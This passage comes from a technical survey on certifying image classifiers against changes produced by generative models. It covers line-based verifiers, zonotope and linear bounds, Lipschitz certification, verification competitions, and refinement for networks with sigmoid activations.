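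Mirman and colleagues required sampling to reach a width of 0.002, matching ApproxLine's best result, at a demanding 99.99% confidence. If the true fraction is 0.9, this takes about 1.4 million generated images. To keep the confidence level valid, they then discarded the samples and drew a new set of the estimated size, which roughly doubles the work. A width of 0.02 would need about a hundredth as many images. Sampling is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who needs only a rough figure and can accept a small chance of error, while ApproxLine's advantage is very narrow bounds that hold with certainty.

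More precise zonotope methods needed too much memory for the face networks, so Mirman and colleagues tested them on handwritten digits, where those methods proved nothing. Exact analysis succeeded on the digits but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. The preprint is inconsistent about the size of the digit networks. Its main text gives 74,128 and 23,820 neurons, nearly the same as for the face networks, but the layers listed in its appendix add up to 14,512 and 4,804, which together are about a fifth of the face networks' total. If the appendix is right, network size may explain why exact analysis fitted in memory on digits but often did not on faces.

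In a smaller experiment, the path ran from the code of a photograph to the code of its mirror image, so that the decoded head turned. None of the 40 attributes describes pose, so ideally none should change. Mirman and colleagues compared four autoencoders, two VAEs and two versions of CycleAE, with 32- or 64-dimensional codes. They proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stay correct along the entire path, even in the worst case. Whenever a proof failed, the attribute did change somewhere on the path, so the failure was not due to lost precision. CycleAE with 64-dimensional codes did best. The quantitative bounds were less than $3 \times 10^{-6}$ wide and each took 30 to 50 seconds to compute.

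The other experiment added a moustache. An attribute vector $m$ is usually the average code of faces with the attribute minus the average code of faces without it, and here it was computed from 80,000 training images. The path ran from the face's code to that code plus $2m$. ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes stay unchanged along the whole path, including "bald" and "young" but not "NoBeard". The bounds for "NoBeard" were 0.83522 and 0.83528, so the undecided boxes covered only 0.006% of the path. The upper bound is below 1, which proves that the detector's answer changes somewhere on the path. A failed deterministic proof alone would not show this. The last digits of such narrow bounds may be unreliable, because the published pseudocode does not account for rounding errors.

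Each of these two experiments used a single photograph, so the counts of 32 and 30 attributes apply only to two particular paths. A different face could give quite different numbers.

### GenProve and the rate of deterministic proofs

The revised paper appeared in 2021 at PLDI, a programming languages conference, with two additional authors and a new name for the verifier, GenProve. In the abstract, Mirman and colleagues discuss changes in age and hair colour as well as head orientation and moustaches. GenProve still offers deterministic and probabilistic guarantees and represents the generated images as a non-convex set. Yuan and colleagues later used it as one of the verification frameworks in their own tool, GCert, which chooses latent paths differently.

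Deterministic proofs remained hard to obtain. Hanspal and Lomuscio cite a success rate of 23.8% of queries for the 2021 paper's ConvMed model, which has 64,000 activations. They say this is because sending a latent set through a decoder good enough to be useful takes so much computation. In their account, boxes and probabilistic statements are both ways to avoid this much computation.

A query can remain unproved either because the verifier lost too much precision or because the property is false. A classifier could be right on 99.9% of every path and still have a deterministic rate of zero. Without knowing how many of the properties were true, we can't tell how much of the remaining 76.2% is due to lost precision. The rate also can't be compared with the 32 of 40 attributes in the preprint, which came from different networks and a single face. But it does suggest that a user who needs a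 guarantee for every image on a path will often have to settle for bounds on the fraction of images that satisfy the property.

### Why the fraction is not a real-world frequency

A bound of 0.835 applies to only one segment, with equal lengths of that segment weighted equally, so it does not mean the detector is right about 83.5% of the time when someone has a moustache.

This even weighting comes from the choice of coordinates. Suppose a classifier is right on the first 90% of a path and wrong on the last 10%, so the fraction is 0.9. A small layer added before the generator can make the first half of a new path cover the first 90% of the old one, and the second half cover the remaining 10%. The images and the classifier are the same, but the fraction falls to 0.5. A deterministic certificate would not change, because it depends only on which images are in the set.

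The endpoints are also a choice. The moustache path ended at $2m$, and the factor of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of hair. If the detector's output for the beard changed only near the end of that path, stopping at $1.6m$ would have raised the fraction from 0.835 to 1.

A single segment has probability zero under a Gaussian distribution of codes, so a result about it implies nothing about the rest of the latent space. Codes near the middle of a segment can also be unusual, yet a uniform measure gives them as much weight as codes near the ends. In 32 dimensions, codes from a standard Gaussian typically lie about 5.7 from the origin, while the midpoint between two independent codes typically lies about 4 from it. Fewer than 1% of codes are that close to the origin.

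Mirman and colleagues define ApproxLine for any distribution along the segment, including non-uniform ones, for which the verifier divides weights by probability instead of length. For example, one could weight the path using data on how often people hold their heads at each angle. The result would be closer to a frequency, though still only for one person and for the decoder's version of each pose.

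The codes of real intermediate images also need not lie on the path. Hanspal and Lomuscio tested this by encoding images with intermediate amounts of a transformation, such as rotation, and measuring how far these codes lay from the straight line between the codes of the two most extreme images. With a trained VAE, the distances were small for most queries and much smaller than for an untrained baseline, but they were not zero. Paths that followed a discriminator trained to tell real images from fake ones came closer to the codes of the real images. Hanspal and Lomuscio saw no notable difference in verification outcomes across the VAEs they compared.

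## How are bounds carried through a generator and a classifier together?

ExactLine and ApproxLine analyze networks along a line through latent space. A proof that covers pose, lighting and expression at once needs a latent set with at least three dimensions, which no finite collection of lines can fill. Exact analysis is infeasible for such sets, so verifiers over-approximate the values at each layer. Zonotopes and linear bounds take more memory than the boxes of interval arithmetic but keep much of the dependence between neurons.

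### Bounds through the layers of a decoder

Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, write a zonotope as

$$Z(c, E) = \{c + Ey : \|y\|_\infty \le 1\}.$$

The zonotope $Z(c, E)$ is the set of points $c + Ey$, where $c$ is the centre and each entry of $y$ lies between −1 and 1. All the neurons in a layer share the same $y$. A latent box is a zonotope with one column of $E$ for each latent coordinate. An affine layer with weights $A$ and biases $b$ maps $Z(c, E)$ exactly to $Z(Ac + b, AE)$.

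Most layers of a typical decoder are affine. A transposed convolution multiplies a small kernel by each input value and adds up the overlapping copies to make a larger image. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies each value into a block of pixels, and bilinear upsampling takes fixed weighted averages. Batch normalisation in a trained network subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation. A zonotope passes through all of these operations without losing precision, but it does lose precision in instance normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation from the current image.

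A ReLU causes a loss only when the verifier can't tell whether its input is positive. If the input $x$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the output satisfies

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(x - l).$$

For inputs between −1 and 1, this puts the output between $x/2$ and $x/2 + 1/2$. The zonotope needs a new column to represent the gap between the two lines, so it grows with every undecided ReLU. Jordan and Dimakis treat tanh and sigmoid the same way, with the closest pair of parallel lines that encloses the curve. Their lines are tighter than those of DeepZ, an earlier zonotope method.

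Linear-bound methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly allow the upper and lower lines to have different slopes, and CROWN works backwards from the classifier's score. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, set out the procedure. Suppose the verifier has shown that the score is at least $Ah + c$, where $h$ lists the outputs of some layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient in $A$ is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Repeating this through the classifier and then the decoder gives a bound $A_0 z + c_0$ in terms of the latent code. Over a latent box with centre $z_0$ and radius $\epsilon$, the lowest value of this bound is

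$$A_0 z_0 - \epsilon\|A_0\|_1 + c_0.$$

Take again the small network with $z_1 \in [0, 1]$, $z_2 \in [-1, 1]$, $a_1 = 2z_1 - z_2 + 2$ and $a_2 = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2$, where the margin is $\text{ReLU}(a_1) - \text{ReLU}(a_2)$. Its true minimum is 1, but interval arithmetic guarantees only −1. Since $a_1$ is always positive, its ReLU changes nothing. The range of $a_2$ is $[-4, 2]$, so the upper line for its ReLU is $(a_2 + 4)/3$. Substituting this line gives

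$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; \tfrac{4}{3}z_1 - \tfrac{5}{3}z_2 + \tfrac{4}{3},$$

which is lowest at $z = (0, 1)$, where it equals $-1/3$. This is better than −1 but still not a proof.

### Why the two networks need one set of bounds

Suppose a generator outputs two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that both equal $z \in [0, 1]$, and a classifier computes the score $x_1 - x_2 + 0.1$. If the verifier bounds each pixel separately and passes the two intervals to the classifier, it bounds the score between −0.9 and 1.1. If it keeps both pixels in terms of $z$, the score is $z - z + 0.1$, which is exactly 0.1.

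With separate intervals, a more precise analysis of the classifier would not help. The intervals include the image $(0, 1)$, which the generator never produces but whose true score is −0.9. The verifier has discarded the relation between the pixels before it reaches the classifier, and it cannot recover that relation there.

Generated images often contain blocks of equal pixels because of nearest-neighbour upsampling. A classifier filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels gives zero inside such a block, but if each pixel is bounded by a separate interval, the bounds on the filter's output allow almost any value.

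Joint bounds still describe a convex set, so they fail on the bent path of the earlier two-pixel generator until the verifier splits the path at $t = 0.5$. The finding by Mirman and colleagues that convex relaxations cannot prove meaningful bounds for generated paths applies to relaxing the whole path in one pass. A verifier that splits the problem can succeed if it has enough compute for the number of splits required.

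### Splitting codes and splitting neurons

Halving the range of $z_1$ once and recomputing the lines is enough to complete the proof for the small network, because it guarantees a margin of 0.2 on the lower half and 0.4 on the upper half. Halving the range of $z_2$ instead guarantees a margin of 2 on the lower half but exactly 0 on the upper half, which is just short of a proof.

The verifier could also split on the sign of $a_2$. If $a_2$ is negative, its ReLU outputs zero and the margin is $a_1$. If $a_2$ is positive, the margin is $a_1 - a_2 = 4 - 3z_2$. With this neuron split, the margin is at least 1 in both cases, which is the true minimum.

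Splitting the latent set into cells narrows the range of every neuron at once, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten cells per axis make 100 cells in two dimensions and $10^{32}$ in 32, which would take about $3 \times 10^{18}$ years to check at a million cells per second. Even one cut per axis makes over four billion cells in 32 dimensions. Practical verifiers cut only where the bounds are too loose, which can greatly reduce the number of cells, but a short latent code helps only if it has very few coordinates or the property varies very few of them.

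Neuron splitting can produce up to $2^m$ cases for $m$ undecided ReLUs, a limit that doesn't depend directly on the latent dimension. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, supports both kinds of splitting. Its developers reported in 2025 that removing already-proved parts of the remaining cases could cut the total running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

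A verifier can split a ReLU at its kink at zero, but a smooth activation such as tanh has no kink, so the verifier also has to choose where to split. Shi and colleagues' method, GenBaB, chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides of the split. It computes these points in advance, which took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per model, and stores them in a table. To choose which neuron to split, it uses stored linear bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the result.

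GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN. Shi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 images that simple linear bounds could not verify and attacks could not break. On a network with four layers of 100 GELU neurons, it raised the number of proofs from 44 to 82 out of 100. With 500 neurons per layer, the increase was from 27 to 39. The tests used pixel perturbations of at most 1/255 and did not include a generator. The method should help with the tanh or sigmoid output layers of decoders, for which Wu and colleagues had designed a separate refinement method. However, the results also show that proofs quickly become harder as smooth networks get wider.

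### How wide decoders multiply undecided ReLUs

A decoder expands a short code into thousands of values, and a change in one latent coordinate can affect most of them. One of the generators Jordan and Dimakis tested follows DCGAN, a convolutional GAN. It takes 100 random numbers and has three hidden layers with 256, 128 and 64 channels. If the width and height double at each step from 4 by 4 to 32 by 32, the hidden layers contain 28,672 ReLUs.

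Suppose a tenth of the neurons are undecided over some latent box. The zonotope for the image then has nearly 3,000 columns, although the latent set has only 100 dimensions, and neuron splitting has up to $2^{2867}$ cases. Many of these cases can't occur, but the verifier still has to rule them out. Undecided neurons also lead to more undecided neurons, because each one loosens the next layer's ranges, making them more likely to include zero.

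This helps explain why Hanspal and Lomuscio could certify so few latent balls. Ranges along a few chosen axes leave fewer neurons undecided and make latent splitting computationally practical.

### Certified Lipschitz bounds for generators

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the image can change as the code changes. For a generator $G$ and a latent set $Z$, Jordan and Dimakis bound

$$L = \sup_{z, z' \in Z} \frac{\|G(z) - G(z')\|_1}{\|z - z'\|_\infty},$$

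the largest total pixel change per unit of latent change. If a classifier is certified for every image within $\ell_1$ distance $\rho$ of $G(z_0)$, the composed network is certified for every code in $Z$ within $\rho/L$ of $z_0$.

The ZLip algorithm first passes a zonotope forwards through the network to find the range of each neuron's input. These ranges limit the slope of each activation. A ReLU's slope is 0 or 1 if the range fixes the sign of its input, and otherwise can be anything from 0 to 1. ZLip then passes a second zonotope backwards, as gradients are passed in training, to enclose all the gradients that can occur. Finding the largest norm in this zonotope is NP-hard, so ZLip computes a slightly larger value with a linear programme that takes linear time.

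On a latent box of radius 0.05, ZLip gave much lower bounds than Fast-Lip, which uses intervals instead of zonotopes. For generators trained on handwritten digits, the average bounds were:

| Generator | ZLip bound | Fast-Lip bound | ZLip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small VAE | 681 | 6,300 | 0.8 s |
| Convolutional VAE | 875 | 35,800 | 1.4 s |
| Large VAE | 6,560 | 57,100,000 | 1.4 s |
| DCGAN | 434,000 | 22,400,000 | 3.5 s |

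Another experiment measured how much of the improvement comes from tracking the relations between neurons, which boxes ignore. On the large VAE with latent radius 0.1, using boxes in both the forward and backward passes made the bound about 26,000 times looser than ZLip's. Using boxes only in the forward pass made it about 1,360 times looser, and using them only in the backward pass made it about 27 times looser.

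A bound can be much tighter than a competing one and still be too loose to be useful. For the convolutional VAE, moving each latent coordinate by up to 0.05 changes the image by at most $875 \times 0.05 \approx 44$ in total, or about 0.06 per pixel on average over 784 pixels. The same calculation for DCGAN gives 21,700, but its pixels lie between −1 and 1, so two images can differ by at most 1,568 in total. The DCGAN bound is informative only when each latent coordinate changes by less than about 0.004.

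Jordan and Dimakis don't know the true Lipschitz constants of these generators, so part of the large DCGAN value may reflect real sensitivity. Their tests on a classifier with two inputs and six hidden layers suggest that much of the growth at larger radii comes from looseness in the bound. When the radius rose from 0.01 to 1, the ZLip bound rose from 298 to 5,810, while a sampling-based estimate rose only from 295 to 904. They consider that estimate fairly accurate for networks with few inputs.

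Multiplying a Lipschitz constant for the generator by one for the classifier also treats the two networks separately. In the example with two equal pixels, the generator's constant is 2 and the score's is 1, so the bound on the score's change is 2 when $z$ changes by 1, although the score stays constant. Applying ZLip to the generator and classifier together would be a better way to certify the composed network.

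### Verifying a communication system against generated noise

*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) combines an exact encoding of one generator with joint bounds for the rest of the system. In semantic communication, a transmitter encodes an image as a short latent vector and sends only that vector by radio. The receiver decodes the vector into an image, which a classifier labels. The attacker can't see the message and uses a small neural network, the generator being analysed, to turn random numbers $r$, called the trigger, into noise that disrupts the latent vector.

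Their framework, VSCAN, writes this noise generator as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input $v$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $\hat v$, the constraints are

$$\hat v \ge v, \quad \hat v \ge 0, \quad \hat v \le au, \quad \hat v \le v - l(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The neuron's output must be zero if $a = 0$ and equal to its input if $a = 1$. The encoding is exact, but the solver may have to consider both values of $a$ for every undecided neuron. This is feasible here because the generator has only three layers with 32 neurons.

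VSCAN computes the minimum and maximum of each noise coordinate under a limit on the attacker's power. It passes these intervals, along with a variable amount of blur and natural channel noise, to a standard verifier that analyses the encoder, decoder and classifier as one network. Using separate intervals discards the relations between the noise coordinates, as in the two-pixel example, so some counterexamples may use noise that the attacker's network cannot produce. VSCAN has to check these counterexamples by attacking the full chain from the trigger onwards. The noise generator is small, so attaching it to the decoder and bounding everything together might have proved more properties, although the power limit would then apply in the middle of the network.

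VSCAN proved 263 of 600 properties on the FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets, and attacks found 291 violations. A separate experiment varied the length of the transmitted vector, with 300 properties for each length. Using the verifier NeuralSAT, the results were:

| Latent dimensions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 |
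| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 |

Le and colleagues' results support the claim that short codes are easier to verify, but not their stronger conclusion that short codes are more secure. As the code gets longer, the number of successful attacks falls slightly, and nearly all the cases that are no longer proved time out. A 64-dimensional system might be just as robust as a 16-dimensional one without any verifier being able to prove it in the time allowed.

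The proofs also cover less than they seem to. VSCAN limits the natural noise in each coordinate to three standard deviations. If the coordinates are independent, the noise stays within this limit in about 96% of transmissions with 16 coordinates, but only about 84% with 64. For FashionMNIST, Le and colleagues divide the trigger range from −1 to 1 into ten intervals and appear to use the same interval for every coordinate. In 16 dimensions, the ten cubes this produces fill only $10^{-15}$ of the trigger space, though the noise intervals may also cover noise from other triggers.

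### What verifiers could handle by 2026

The annual verification competition has included generators for several years. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eight of that year's networks joined a conditional GAN to its discriminator. These networks had 500,000 to 68 million parameters and generated images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. Each had just five inputs, which the 21 properties restricted to small ranges. The time limits averaged about 17 minutes per property. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool solved it.

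Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's vision transformers for pixel perturbations have only about 70,000 parameters, because their designers made them small enough for verification to be feasible. But they have 3,072 inputs, and attention multiplies varying quantities together, which requires further relaxation.

α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It accepts convolutions, residual connections, transformers and general computation graphs, with activations including ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, so the layers of an ordinary GAN or VAE decoder are within its range. Whether its bounds are tight enough is a separate matter, which depends on the latent set and the number of undecided neurons.

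NNV, which came fifth in 2026, uses star sets. These resemble zonotopes but allow additional linear constraints on the shared unknowns, which can specify which side of a split the set represents. NNV can compute exact results for some networks and over-approximations for others. For larger networks, it can also use conformal prediction, which gives only statistical certificates.

Marabou encodes verification as a constraint problem and supports many linear, piecewise-linear and smooth operations. It came third in VNN-COMP 2024, where it also entered the GAN benchmark, but was not among the ranked tools in 2025 or 2026. Errors in the verifier itself can also make its results unreliable. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault on vision transformers, where the optimiser that Marabou called could report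 that no counterexample existed when one was expected. Shi and colleagues also noticed that a published Marabou result listed 96 images as proved robust on a sigmoid network, although attacks had shown that at most 92 could be.

The largest generated images in these experiments are 64 by 64 pixels. StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, produces faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from 512-dimensional codes. A zonotope for one of its colour images, with a column for each latent coordinate, would take about 6.4 gigabytes in single precision, and each undecided neuron would add another column. StyleGAN also multiplies its feature maps by numbers computed from the code, so even its convolutions are not affine in the latent input.

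Diffusion models are harder to bound because they turn noise into an image by applying a denoising network many times, and looseness in the bounds accumulates across steps. If every step widened the bounds by 20%, they would be about 9,000 times too wide after 50 steps. The starting noise also has as many coordinates as the image or compressed image being denoised, so dividing the latent set into cells is impractical unless the property fixes nearly all the coordinates. It is unclear whether anyone has carried a useful deterministic bound through a full diffusion model or a generator of StyleGAN's size. Sampling avoids these obstacles because it needs only the generator's outputs, but it gives a statistical certificate.

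## How are classifiers certified against distribution shifts learned from data?

A distribution shift is a difference between the images in a classifier's training set and the images it receives in use, such as fog or a change in lighting. Verifying a classifier against fog requires a set of latent codes that produces foggy images and little else. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, showed how to train a generator that provides such a set, and tested classifiers on it with attacks and sampling. Wu and colleagues later built a verifier that gives deterministic certificates for the same kind of set.

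### Learning the set from pairs of images

The training data are pairs $(x, \tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is a shifted version of the clean image $x$, for example the same room under a different lamp. Training requires collecting these pairs but not describing the shift.

The generator is part of a conditional VAE, a variational autoencoder whose networks also receive the clean image. During training, an encoder takes the clean image and its perturbed version $\tilde{x}$ and outputs a distribution over codes. The decoder $G$ takes the clean image and a code from this distribution and is trained to reconstruct $\tilde{x}$. The prior network takes only the clean image and outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$ for each latent coordinate. Training minimises both the reconstruction error and the difference between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's.

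That penalty makes the model usable on new images. When someone verifies a classifier on a new photograph, there is no shifted version to give the encoder, so the prior network has to predict from the clean photograph alone where the codes of plausible shifts lie. The learned perturbation set $S(x)$ then consists of the images $G(x, \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x))$ with $\|z\| \le \delta$.

The code only has to describe the change, because the decoder already has the clean image. Wong and Kolter say this is why their images lack the blur typical of VAEs. It also means $z = 0$ produces an image with an average amount of the shift. For fog, the set is centred on a moderately foggy photograph, and the clean photograph may lie outside it.

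Wong and Kolter check the quality of a learned set by searching it for the closest match to a real shifted image. The average error was 0.005 on CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 kinds of synthetic blur, weather and digital corruption, and 0.006 on a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. If these are mean squared errors for pixels between 0 and 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.07 or 0.08. Wong and Kolter also prove that this error is small if training goes well enough.

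Attacks inside the learned set, at a latent radius of 3.9, reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 17.8%. Training on the corrupted images raised this to 37.2%, and adversarial training inside the learned set raised it to 66.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Wong and Kolter certified classifiers by applying randomised smoothing to the latent code, so their guarantees are statistical.

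### Why the radius has no fixed meaning

The radius $\delta$ is measured in units of the spread $\sigma(x)$, which the prior network computes separately for each image. Suppose the code has one coordinate, which the decoder uses as the thickness of the fog. If $\sigma(x)$ is 0.5 for a photograph of a ship and 2 for a photograph of a frog, then $\delta = 0.1$ allows the thickness to vary by up to 0.05 in either direction for the ship and up to 0.2 for the frog. The frog's certificate therefore covers a range four times as wide at the same radius.

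Changing the generator causes the same problem. Suppose a second model has the same decoder, but the spreads from its prior network are twice as large. It reaches the same images at $\delta = 0.1$ that the first model reached at $\delta = 0.2$. The largest certified radius halves, although the classifier and the certified images are the same.

### How to verify a network with hundreds of sigmoids

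For a fixed image, the composed network's only input is $z$, which has just eight coordinates in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. The difficulty is at the other end of the generator, where a sigmoid,

$$\rho(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}},$$

keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. An MNIST generator has 784 sigmoids, one per pixel, and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072. In the smallest composed network, they outnumber the ReLUs by about three to one.

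Earlier verifiers for generators, including the one by Mirman and colleagues, required piecewise-linear networks. Other verifiers accepted sigmoids but enclosed each one between fixed bounds. If the bounds were too loose, these verifiers had no way to tighten them and continue. Wu and colleagues solved this with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a well-known technique in formal verification. Their procedure has four steps:

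1. Replace each sigmoid with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it, over the range of inputs the sigmoid can receive. Keep the ReLUs exact.
2. Use a piecewise-linear verifier, here Marabou, to search for a latent code and neuron values that satisfy these constraints and lead to a wrong label. If there are none, the property is proved.
3. Check whether each pixel value in the counterexample equals the sigmoid of its input. If they all match, the counterexample is real and the property is false.
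4. Otherwise, choose some of the sigmoids that don't match. For each, add a bound that has at most two straight pieces, touches the true curve at the counterexample's input, and excludes its false pixel value. Then return to step 2.

For example, let a sigmoid's input $v$ range from 0 to 4, so that the pixel ranges from 0.5 to 0.982. The straight line between these endpoints is a valid lower bound, but at $v = 2$ it allows pixel values as low as 0.741, while the true value is 0.881. Suppose the verifier finds a counterexample with $v = 2$ and a pixel value of 0.75, which is spurious because the pixel is too dark. The new lower bound connects $(0, 0.5)$, $(2, 0.881)$ and $(4, 0.982)$ with straight lines. It excludes the false value and reduces the largest error from about 0.14 to 0.04.

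This procedure is sound because every bound it adds is true of the real sigmoid, so the constraints over-approximate the real network and never exclude a value it can produce. If they allow no wrong label, the real network can't give one either. Wu and colleagues prove that their choice of slopes never cuts into the curve. They distinguish cases by whether the curve bends upwards, downwards or both over the input range. If it bends upwards throughout and the false value lies below it, a single tangent line is enough to exclude that value.

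Each round provably eliminates the counterexample that triggered it, but the loop isn't guaranteed to end, because a smooth curve always leaves a gap for another spurious counterexample. In practice, a time limit ends the search.

### Why the bounds should come late

A bound with two pieces behaves like a ReLU, because the verifier may have to consider each piece separately. In fact, if the kink is at $p$ and the slopes are $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the bound equals

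$$\rho(p) + \gamma\, r(v - p),$$

where $r$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by $\beta/\gamma$. Such a function is called a leaky ReLU, and many verifiers support it. Adding one for every pixel of an MNIST image could create $2^{784}$ combinations. Wu and colleagues therefore add at most 30 bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round.

They also tried adding two-piece bounds above and below every sigmoid from the start. On five of the six MNIST pairs of generator and classifier, this certified a smaller average radius than keeping the original straight-line bounds on all of them. The extra cases evidently outweighed the gain in precision. Most pixels probably have little effect on whether a particular proof succeeds, and the counterexamples help identify those that do.

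### How much refinement added

Wu and colleagues measured the largest $\delta$ they could certify for each of 100 test images, increasing it in steps of 0.02 with 20 minutes for each attempt. They tested shear, which slants a digit sideways, on MNIST and synthetic fog on CIFAR-10. The average radii for the first pair of networks on each dataset were:

| Dataset and shift | Linear bounds alone | With branch and bound | With refinement as well |
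|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shear | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |

Refinement certified the largest average radius on all ten pairs of networks tested. Most of the improvement came from branch and bound on the ReLUs, which raised the average by 25% to 41%. Refining the sigmoids added another 5% to 13%. On the first MNIST pair, the average time at the largest certified radius rose from 7.8 to 84.1 seconds.

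The gain could be modest even if refinement works well. No sound verifier can certify a radius that contains a real counterexample, and branch and bound may already have been close to this limit on many images. Attacks on the same images would have shown how much room for improvement was left.

The table also can't show whether the classifiers handle fog better than shear, because the two rows' radii come from different generators. Even for a single shift, the radius depends on the generator. With the first MNIST classifier, replacing the generator's hidden layer of 200 neurons with one of 400 reduced the average certified radius from 0.157 to 0.118. The wider generator may be harder to analyse, or it may produce more shear for the same $\delta$.

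A separate test used ordinary pixel perturbations and started from PRIMA, which gets tighter bounds by bounding groups of neurons together. Adding refinement increased the number of certified images on all four sigmoid networks. The largest increase was from 57 to 96, on a network with nine layers of 100 neurons. The figure of 96 may be the impossible Marabou result that Shi and colleagues noticed, in which case at least four of the 96 proofs are wrong. A software bug would explain the errors without contradicting the proof that the algorithm is sound.

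### What the certified sets contain

Wu and colleagues then fixed the radius and counted how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify for each of ten combinations of dataset and shift. Six of these were:

| Dataset and shift | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
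| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such counts to find the shifts to which a network is most vulnerable. This works only if equal radii mean comparable changes, which they may not, because each row has its own generator. Counts can be compared along a row, where the same generator produces a larger set as $\delta$ grows, but not down a column. For example, rotation has the lowest count at $\delta = 0.1$, but that may be because its generator learned from digits turned by up to 60 degrees in either direction.

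For rotation, we can roughly convert $\delta$ into degrees. Suppose one latent coordinate controls the angle, and the model has perfectly learned a uniform distribution of angles from −60 to 60 degrees. Then $\delta = 0.1$ covers about 5 degrees on either side of the average, and $\delta = 0.5$ covers about 23. A real generator won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation suggests that many certificates cover only a small part of the shift in the training data.

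The latent distribution is further evidence that typical shifts can lie far outside the sets that deterministic verifiers can handle. The prior network models shifts as Gaussian, with $z$ measured in standard deviations. If only one coordinate matters, the range from −0.1 to 0.1 contains 8% of the shifts drawn from this distribution, and the range from −0.5 to 0.5 contains 38%. If all eight coordinates matter and the latent set is a box, the share at $\delta = 0.5$ is below 0.05%. In a different model, Wong and Kolter's for CIFAR-10, half of the encoded shifts were more than 3.9 from the centre, although the radii of the two models aren't directly comparable.

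An image may be missing from the counts because it has a real counterexample or because the verifier ran out of time. The running times help indicate which is more common. For shear at $\delta = 0.5$, where no image was certified, the average was 135.6 seconds. If this average includes every run, at most 11 of the 100 runs can have reached the 20-minute limit, and most of the others presumably ended with a real counterexample. If it excludes the runs that timed out, it is less informative.

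Some of these counterexamples may have little to do with the size of the set. Wu and colleagues selected images that the classifier labels correctly when clean, but the set is centred on a shifted version of the image. If the classifier already mislabels that version, at $z = 0$, no positive radius can be certified.

### Small networks and synthetic shifts

The CIFAR-10 classifiers in these experiments have two convolutional layers with three filters each, followed by a layer of 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet verify popular architectures such as ResNet. The results show that a verifier can handle thousands of sigmoids when the shift has eight latent coordinates and the networks are shallow, but they are weak evidence about how it would perform on photographs at a useful resolution.

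Wu and colleagues generated their "real-world" shifts with a program that applies a randomly chosen strength of fog, blur or shear to each image, which gives an unlimited supply of perfectly matched pairs. Pairs with real fog would be harder to obtain, because they would require photographs of the same scene with and without fog, with nothing else changing position. Wu and colleagues note that collecting such data may be expensive, though possibly worth the cost in safety-critical applications.

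For shear, rotation and brightness, a verifier doesn't need the learned generator, since it can use the formula for the transformation directly. But the formula also makes these shifts a good test of the generator. One could slant a digit by a known amount and check whether the result lies in the certified set, or how far outside it lies. Wu and colleagues instead show samples as evidence that the generators capture the shifts. The samples look plausible, but that doesn't establish that the generators can produce every degree of slant.

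Wong and Kolter's lighting photographs are a more realistic case, which they used to train networks that label the material at each point of a scene. Under attacks at the largest radius, networks trained adversarially inside the learned set reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for networks trained on the differently lit photographs. Without an attack, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on those photographs, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%.

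### The effect of training

To find out which training methods make certification easier, Wu and colleagues compared four MNIST classifiers under learned shear, using the first 500 correctly classified images for each. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the label equally well in several training environments. Adversarial training uses the worst pixel perturbations it can find. Model-based data augmentation instead trains on shifted images from a generative model. The results, in per cent, were:

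| Training method | Accuracy on generated images | Certified at $\delta = 0.05$ | Certified at $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.7 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.5 | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| Model-based augmentation | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

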